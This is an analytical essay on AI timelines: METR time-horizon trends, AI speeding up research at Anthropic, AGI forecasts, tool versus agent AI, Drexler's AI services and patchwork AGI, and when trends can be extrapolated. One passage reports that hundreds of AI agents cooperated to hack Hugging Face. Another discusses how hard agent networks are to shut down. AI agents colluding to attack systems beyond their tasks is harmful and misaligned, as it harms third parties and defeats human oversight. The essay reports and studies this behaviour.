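The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit extrapolations from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Projections based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR times people who don't know the project, which could account for up to a factor of ten. A trend that doubles every four months would make up the remaining factor of three or four in about eight months, so a constant gap of that size would hardly affect a forecast. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October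 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures suggest how progress could look fast to METR and slow to Naam. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's curve to them gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it is consistent with agents becoming able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

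Which horizon matters depends on how easily people can recognise a good result. If an agent is trying to make a program run faster, a researcher can launch ten attempts, time each resulting version and keep the fastest, so a 50% success rate may be enough. If the agent writes an argument about which experiments to run next year, someone has to read it closely and might still be fooled.

Models' weak judgement is the best current evidence for the missing-ingredient view. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. We can't tell from these results whether models lack something basic or developers just haven't yet found good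 ways to train judgement.

### Research speed at Anthropic

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. In November, METR reported a larger effect after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

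The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, less than double. But METR also found that AI's share was growing, so Anthropic's September statement may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

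The estimate of 1.9 is fragile. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees estimated that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Either they overestimate the benefit, or something such as waiting for experiments to finish keeps most of it from reaching the final model.

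Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

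If the acceleration is real, it supports an earlier date for automated AI research more strongly than it supports an intelligence explosion afterwards. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first step now looks much stronger to Davidson than before. The second could still fail, because researchers need compute to run experiments, and extra labour can't replace it indefinitely. A speed-up of about two without a shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit, but the limit could still start to matter at a speed-up of five or ten.

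### Forecasts of AGI

METR's report led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that even the people most worried about AI risks commonly think the extreme ones are still a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with AI Futures and puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

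Other forecasts give dates decades later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

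| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "first general AI system" | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | the same | 2050 |
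| AI researchers, 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts put the full automation of jobs 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task, though such machines could presumably do every job. Part of the reason for the gap is that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. AI Futures' milestone requires AI to master one occupation that suits it unusually well, while the expert panel's covers all non-physical occupations, so AI can't reach it until it masters the hardest one.

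The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A conditional median of 2050 therefore means roughly a 40% chance by then, not 50%. The panel answered before most of the results described here, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model instead starts from estimates of how much computing brains and evolution required.

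Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition, since people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Comparing the first and fifth rows of the table supports this. AI Futures and the expert panel could both be right, because AI might automate its own research in 2027 and still fall short in some occupation until 2050. But AI would then have to keep falling short there despite more than twenty years of automated research, and few people who expect AI to automate its research by 2027 also expect such a long delay.

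## One unified agent or many cooperating systems

If machine learning produces AI that can automate its own research, that AI might be a unified agent that chooses what to study, runs the experiments and remembers the results. It might instead be thousands of AI services, each doing a small part of the work for whoever asks. Most of the arguments about which is more likely date from before AI could do much research, and the systems companies have built since don't fit either description well.

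### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" as a safer alternative to agents. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then shows the user that action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. A map program that suggests a route is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people slow tools down. If a person must approve each step of a process, and this takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast tool can only double the overall speed. The person may also stop being useful. In chess teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including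 mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Customers also prefer to hand over a whole job, much as a traveler would rather be taken to a destination than given directions. AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

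Gwern's more interesting argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate drugs and can run 1,000 tests. A fixed plan would test each drug 100 times. An agent could drop the obvious failures after a few tests and use the remaining tests on the close contenders. Gwern cites research in which well-designed experiments gained 50% or more over an even split.

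He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only report its answer, as a tool does, so being able to act can't make it worse. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out the resources needed to train an agent and check what it does.

These arguments favour systems that act over systems that only advise, but they don't show that one agent would do better than many. A service that can choose which 1,000 tests to run for a single project has the same advantage of choosing its own data, even though its job ends after those tests.

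### Whether a small lead would grow

A single agent might still come to dominate if the first good one pulled away from its rivals. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson, who had earlier argued that ems might come before designed AI, began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

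The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

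Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads tend to be larger when past wins make future wins easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can learn from each other, share standards or buy parts from each other. He thought the outcomes of farming and industry had been less lopsided than that of the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

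Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions matter but focused mostly on cumulative advantage and what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

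A simple model shows how much depends on recursivity. Suppose one project has a capability of 1.1 and its rival has 1.0. If both double every year, the leader will still be 10% ahead after a decade. Now suppose that a project's growth rate is proportional to its own capability x, so that

dx/dt = r × x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − r × x₀ × t).

By time 0.9/r, the leader is at 110 and the rival only at 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. But if the rival can copy most of the leader's improvements, the gap closes again. Real growth wouldn't follow this equation for long, because the equation's solution reaches infinity in a finite time, but milder feedback of the same kind would also widen the lead.

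Engelbart is weaker evidence about AI than Hanson suggested. His tools helped people write and share documents, but people still had to do the thinking, which limited how much the tools could speed up their own improvement. AI that does research partly removes that limit. Hanson's point about leaks has held up better. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's visible acceleration comes from catching up with competitors, which would mean that no leader has pulled away from the field. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because the details could help others go faster. If companies get better at keeping such secrets, the field will become more like UberTool.

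Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly debated whether one project would get far ahead, which is a separate question from whether its AI would be a single agent.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people value AI for the tasks it performs, and that bounded systems could perform all of them. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

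A bounded system can still know a great deal. Drexler's example is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on history, psychology and chemistry to choose the right words, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will have no computing time left for anything else.

Drexler thought that such systems could also produce the feedback loop that Good expected from a machine that designs better machines. His argument has three steps:

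1. By assumption, advances in AI can automate or speed up every human task.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI can therefore speed up all of AI research.

One AI service might propose network designs, another test them and a third look for errors, while people choose the goals. The research community as a whole would improve AI faster and faster, much as it does now but with less human labour, and no system would have to rewrite itself.

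The argument shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a unified agent, but not that services would produce one first. Drexler also claimed that general agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do anything an agent could. That services could do this is close to true by definition, since he counted building new services and coordinating existing ones as services themselves, and wrote that "comprehensive" effectively means the same as "general". It is still an open question whether a collection of services would be as fast, cheap and capable as one agent.

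He had some practical reasons to think so. Engineers can test each part separately, replace it, or have a competing system check its work. Learning also works better when it is centralised, because an AI product, unlike a person, isn't limited to one individual's experience. If a company runs N self-driving cars and pools their data, it gathers experience N times as fast as one car could, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N.

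### Patchwork AGI

In Drexler's account, developers build most AI services on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a less orderly possibility, which it calls patchwork AGI, where general intelligence first appears in a network of agents although none of them has it alone.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D runs code to find trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Standard communication protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents find and use each other's skills and tools, so a network like this could grow without anyone designing the whole thing.

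Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour many cooperating systems. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. That creates a market for specialised agents and for software that sends each job to the right one. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later. If connecting them becomes nearly free, the network could grow quickly, and a better coordinating agent might suddenly increase the network's abilities.

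The financial report is a weak example of collective intelligence, because Agent A can't do the job alone only for lack of search, document reading and code execution, and a developer could give it all three. A network is more clearly necessary when a job involves more information than one agent can handle at once, such as a program with far more code than fits in a model's working memory. Even this advantage may shrink as models improve. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizons on software tasks below three hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The more a single agent can do, the less likely a network is to become general first.

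Patchwork AGI would also be hard to recognise. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network all at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but their members can't solve alone. The network might also include people. The researchers would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs such as laboratory work.

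### Designing a drug

A company that wants a drug for a kidney disease could give the whole job to a unified agent. The agent reads the research, picks a protein to block and designs molecules that might block it. It orders the most informative laboratory tests, then revises the molecules. If the results suggest that the protein matters less than expected, the agent switches to another without asking. When it plans the clinical trial, it still remembers why it rejected the earlier candidates.

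With AI services, a human research director would run the project. One service ranks the proteins, and the director chooses one. A second service proposes 10,000 molecules, a third predicts which are toxic, and a fourth operates the laboratory robots. Each service has a budget, returns its answer in an agreed form and stops. If the protein is the wrong one, someone has to recognize that from the test results and go back to the ranking.

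Drexler made a similar argument about biomedical research. He pointed out that developing even one treatment draws on many separate areas of competence, and that the law already requires human oversight of clinical work. He therefore saw oversight as part of the task, not a delay that an agent could remove.

In a patchwork, the company might ask one agent for a drug, and that agent would buy the other skills from other firms' agents. The table compares the three arrangements.

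| | Unified agent | AI services | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal? | the agent | the research director | the coordinating agent, or no one in full |
| Where does memory persist? | in the agent's own records | in the company's database and in updated services | in many agents' records, under different owners |
| What if the toxicity predictor is gone? | the agent finds or builds another | the director commissions another | the coordinator buys the skill elsewhere |
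| What if the planner is gone? | the project stops | the company appoints a new director | another agent may take over |

A unified agent is easy to switch off in principle because there is only one thing to stop, but it is the only part that understands the whole project. The services can't continue for long without a person. A patchwork may be the hardest to stop because its parts belong to different people and can replace each other.

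### Objections to the services picture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the theory with Drexler, summed up his doubts as a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argued that it is harder to ensure that a more powerful service is safe by itself, but that less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

#### Integration

Ngo argued that many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. The drug project has the same difficulty. An odd toxicity result might mean that the molecule also blocks a second protein, which could be a better target, but nobody would learn this from a toxicity service that returns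 only a score.

He added that people use mostly the same mental abilities for different jobs. If many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them all and can pick up new tasks quickly. Ngo accepted that such a system might have separate parts, but he objected to parts whose roles people must specify or understand, because training usually finds better arrangements than people can design.

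Drexler answers that complex work already depends on specialists. Organisations can design spacecraft that no single person could, and their departments manage to share enough information to do it. A service could also return a full report instead of a score. Dividing the work can also save money, since a company that screens a million molecules a day won't want to run its most expensive model on each one.

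Progress since 2019 has mostly supported Ngo's view of how to build capable systems. Developers found that one large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and that much of what it learned for one task helped with others. Drexler's case for then dividing the work among several systems is still reasonable, since a general model can do a narrow job.

#### Assembling an agent from services

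Even if services come first, someone could connect them into an agent. Ngo describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. A chief executive takes strategic advice from one service and has another carry it out. Eventually the executive can't improve on either, so the company removes the executive and gives the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. The system that coordinates the other services would also need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, so it would look much like a unified agent.

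Drexler conceded much of this. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. But he disagreed that competition would force leaders to give up control. He argued that speed matters most for tactical decisions, such as how to respond to a cyberattack, while quality matters more for strategy. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly.

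This is plausible for a research director who chooses a protein once every few months, but less so for a trading firm, where a few seconds of human thought can wipe out the profit. It also doesn't help with people who want an agent that pursues an open-ended goal. Drexler himself named systems built to maximise money as a particularly difficult case.

Ngo and Drexler disagreed less than the two labels suggest. Ngo broadly accepted that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed humans at nearly everything. Drexler accepted that general agents would probably follow. They differed mainly on how capable the services would be when those agents arrived, and on whether the services would help people control them.

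### The agents of 2025 and 2026

The agents that AI companies sold in 2025 and 2026 combine features of both pictures. A company trains one general model and runs many copies of it. A user gives a copy a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the copy makes a plan, uses software tools, and may start further copies to handle parts of the job. The copy stops when the job is done, and what it learned survives only in its notes unless the company uses the record of its work to train a later model.

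Each copy is a general planner, as in the unified-agent picture, but a user gives it a goal with an endpoint, as in Drexler's. Research at AI companies currently works in much the same way, with agents completing tasks that would take a person hours while people set the priorities. This is good evidence that services can begin to automate AI research, but not that they can automate all of it.

Asking whether these products are one system or many is therefore not very informative, because they have one set of weights but many goals. Stopping one copy barely affects the others, but a company that withdrew the model would stop them all. Drexler wanted independent systems to check each other, but the copies share the same weaknesses, so one that reviews another's work may miss the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the similarity, because copies of one model are less likely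 to work at cross purposes.

Copies that run separately may still act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer who sells bounded services therefore has to enforce the bounds, since giving each copy its own task doesn't guarantee them.

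### Evidence that would separate the pictures

A fair comparison would give the same model and the same amount of computing power to two arrangements. One would be a single agent with every tool, which keeps its memory throughout a months-long project. The other would be a team of copies with fixed roles and limited memory, which pass each other written results. If the single agent's advantage grew as projects got longer, that would support Ngo's view that integration is an advantage. If the team kept up, Drexler's view would look better. Existing tests with tasks of a few hours can't show much about this, because everything relevant to a short task usually fits in one copy's memory.

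A fair test of patchwork AGI would give each member of the network the same tools and total computing budget as the whole network. Otherwise the network might do better only because it could use more software or computing power. If the network still solved a wide range of problems that none of its members could solve alone, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

What customers buy will also affect whether AI products look more like unified agents or services. If companies increasingly give agents standing goals and let them keep their memories between jobs, today's products will become more like unified agents, even if each still starts as a copy of a shared model. If customers keep paying for finished tasks and resetting the agent afterwards, the products will still be better described as services.

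To judge the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, we need different evidence about how the gap between the leading AI company and its closest competitors changes once AI does most of their research. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the gap will widen as each company's AI improves its successor. Hanson's implies that competitors will keep learning enough from the leader, and from everyone else, to stay close.

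## When a trend can be extrapolated and when a breakthrough is needed

The size of the leading company's lead will matter most once AI does most AI research. Forecasts of when that will happen mainly extrapolate measured trends. These might be ten years too early, but forecasts for the other routes could be further off because they depend more on discoveries that could come next year or not for centuries.

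### Four conditions for extrapolating a trend

A trend can tell us when to expect a goal if four conditions hold:

- Measurement: people have measured some quantity consistently for long enough to show how fast it changes.
- Target: we know which level of that quantity would meet the goal.
- Persistence: the forces behind the trend will last until it reaches that level.
- Completeness: reaching the level is enough, because the goal needs nothing essential that the quantity leaves out.

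Victorian shipbuilding shows how a trend can fail to persist. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that the Royal Navy's largest warships had grown faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never attracted enough traffic and lost money for years. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

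Early aeroplanes show why a trend needs to include every measure that matters. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes kept getting faster while their range was still too short to cross the Atlantic. When one first crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. A chart of crossing speeds would not have shown this jump coming, because it left out range.

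Emulation could develop similarly. If brain maps and computers keep improving while nobody knows the rules by which synapses change, discovering those rules might take emulation from fly brains to much larger ones within a few years.

| Route | Measured? | Target known? | Will the forces persist? | Complete? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | yes | partly | uncertain | no | Mapping is getting cheaper, but a map doesn't contain the rules by which synapses change. |
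| Biological enhancement | yes | partly | probably | no | Genetic scores are improving, but large gains also need new ways to make eggs, sperm or embryos. |
| Brain-computer interfaces | yes | no | uncertain | no | The number of recorded neurons doubles every five to seven years, but no known number would make anyone more intelligent. |
| Machine learning at larger scale | yes | partly | for some years | disputed | METR's time horizons have doubled every three to seven months, but they may leave out judgement or continual learning. |

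No route meets all four conditions. Machine learning comes closest, because the quantity researchers measure is already close to the goal of doing long pieces of research. But nobody knows what time horizon or success rate AI would need to automate research completely.

The target for emulation is uncertain because researchers still don't know how much biological detail a model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list features that might matter, including gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically, and glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons.

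### The price of mapping a neuron

Emulation does have one long series of prices. Mapping each neuron in the worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 in today's money. Schons puts recent projects at about $100 per neuron for small animals such as flies, and Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for zebrafish larvae. If we date the recent price to 2024, it has halved

log₂(16,500 / 100) ≈ 7.4 times in 38 years,

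or about once every 5.2 years.

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one for $1 billion would require a price of about $0.01 per neuron. The price would have to halve about 13 more times to get there from $100. At the old rate, that would take nearly 70 years, until the early 2090s.

The date depends heavily on the budget. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows a threshold of $100 billion on one of its charts. With that budget, a price of $1.16 would be low enough, and the trend would reach that price in the late 2050s.

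The forecast also depends on which animal's cost per neuron it starts from. Checking the software's tracing of a single fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more. Schons estimates that this proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Starting from $1,000 instead of $100 delays the forecast date by about 17 years. With the same halving time, forecasts for a human connectome can therefore range from the 2050s to after 2100.

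#### A step change in proofreading

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025, shows how much a single invention can change the forecast. Tracing software often splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons, and people have to find and correct these errors. PATHFINDER learned from thousands of checked neurons what real ones look like, and it scores each possible join between two fragments by how plausible the resulting shape is. According to Schons, this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

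If proofreading were the whole cost, this would equal 6.3 halvings of the cost (log₂ 80), or about 33 years of progress at the old rate. It would cut the wait for a $1 billion human connectome roughly in half.

But imaging also costs money. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread. If only the proofreading cost falls by a factor of 80, to about $90–260 million, the total falls by a factor of 25 to 38, or about five halvings. Imaging then makes up more than half of the total, so even eliminating the remaining proofreading cost would reduce the total by less than half.

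Imaging is an even larger obstacle for humans. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the human brain at 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. If the cost of imaging rises in proportion, imaging a human brain would cost $480–720 billion, based on the Wellcome Trust's figures. That cost would have to halve about nine times to reach $1 billion, which would take nearly half a century at the old rate, regardless of progress in proofreading.

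Expansion microscopy could reduce this cost, and the non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with protein "barcodes" so that software can tell them apart. The chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. The price was $100 in 2024, so it would have to halve every 11 months, nearly six times as fast as before. The projection assumes that the new methods will work at scale, and the old trend provides little support for that. Google Research still describes human verification as the most time-consuming step, even with PATHFINDER.

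### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

Earlier inventions produced the trend that PATHFINDER appears to break. Faster electron microscopes and AI that traces neurons caused much of the fall in price from $16,500 to $100. A line drawn between two distant prices makes progress look steadier than it was.

Computer chips have a much better record. A single technology often follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a limit. One formula for its performance at time t is

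K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ))),

where K is the limit, r sets the speed of growth and τ is the midpoint. If a new technology with a higher limit takes over each time the old one slows down, the stacked S-curves can look like steady exponential growth from a distance.

In *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for such curves in the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made in each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves. In each, transistors per square millimetre rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three. They tentatively linked the waves to inventions such as the planar transistor, the silicon gate and lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers.

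Their search favoured steep rises followed by flat stretches, so it may have exaggerated the plateaus. But the six-wave model also fitted the data better than two successive exponentials, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

AI algorithms may have a similar history. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes tests of individual improvements in how developers train language models. Most of the improvements gave small gains, which together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. This was about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute.

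The switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer helped more as models grew, and so did a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. If this is right, extrapolating algorithmic progress assumes that developers will either find more ideas that help as much or keep increasing compute enough to gain more from the old ones.

It may still be reasonable to assume that a trend will continue after its current technology reaches its limits. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern uses the example of vacuum tubes, the switches in early computers. Someone could have correctly predicted that tubes would soon stop shrinking and still been wrong about the future of computing, because transistors replaced them. To show that a trend will end, a critic has to show that no alternative will take over.

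Someone also has to pay for the alternatives. The DNA sequencing paper *The real cost of sequencing* reports that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and that chip companies have used Moore's law to plan their research. The trend therefore continued partly because companies made it their target and had the money to pursue it. Brain mapping has no comparable industry behind it, so its price is harder to extrapolate over seventy years.

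### How often trends jump

Grace's examples come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), in which the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. The study measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity has been rising by 2 a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

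The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve, or 32%, had at least one jump of a century or more that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all these clear, large jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles.

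AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%.

These shares cover long stretches of history. On average, a trend had a clear, large jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a 70-year extrapolation would have about a 7% chance of including one. The chance may be higher for modern technologies, because most of the jumps came after 1800. Smaller jumps are more common and also matter to a forecast. Using the Wellcome Trust's costs, PATHFINDER's saving equals about 25 years of the old trend in prices.

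Jumps can also change how fast a trend grows afterwards. Grace noticed relatively sharp changes of speed in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress after it than before it.

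Neither of the two AI trends in the study, the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet won that contest in 2012 and helped make neural networks the standard method. The contest had only two earlier years of results, so it is weak evidence. Still, a breakthrough in method need not produce a large jump in performance.

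### Breakthroughs as waiting times

Some requirements have no useful trend to extrapolate. One way to forecast when they will be met is to treat each year of research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Each year without success then lowers the estimate of that chance.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this idea to AGI that costs no more than the human work it replaces. Suppose that the chance of success in the first year is 1/N. In the simplest version of his rule, the chance in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). If we multiply together the chances of failure in each of the next m years, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within those years is

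m / (N + n + m − 1).

Davidson counted from 1956, when AI research began as a field, and his central value for the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300. By the end of 2020, 65 years had passed without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036, was therefore 16/380, or about 4%.

Laplace's rule, which Davidson adapted, starts with a first-year chance of one half. It gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson chose a lower starting value by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. In one comparison, he listed 11 technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. That alone would suggest about a 10% chance by 2036. But projects that never finish have no completion time, so the list makes success look quicker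 than it is.

He also tried counting research effort instead of calendar years. The number of researchers and the compute they used were growing quickly, so many more "attempts" would take place before 2036. This raised his central estimate to 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted compute. His overall estimate was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. The objection is less serious than it sounds, because a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means an even chance of success within 299 years, and one can choose that median directly. But the median is still a guess, and it largely determines the resulting estimate.

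#### What has happened since 2021

Davidson's estimate deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI was to the goal, and that evidence has since changed a great deal. METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to hours, and by July 2026 both of Metaculus's central dates for AGI fell before 2036.

The simple rule's estimate would have moved in the opposite direction. After five more years without AGI, its estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 16/380 to 11/380, or about 3%. The rule treats 2025 as another failed attempt, although the models of 2025 could do far more than those of 2020. Davidson listed the method's failure to account for partial progress among its weaknesses, but he expected this to make near-term estimates too high, since the AI of the time was far from AGI.

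The waiting-time method is now more useful for requirements that show little partial progress, such as finding the slow rules by which synapses change. Suppose we count from the emulation roadmap of 2008 and guess a first-year chance of 1 in 50. After 18 years without success, the chance of finding the rules in the following 20 years is 20/87, or 23%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 200, it is about 8%. Neither guess has much evidence behind it, but the calculation shows what each one implies.

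### Trends and breakthroughs as a matter of degree

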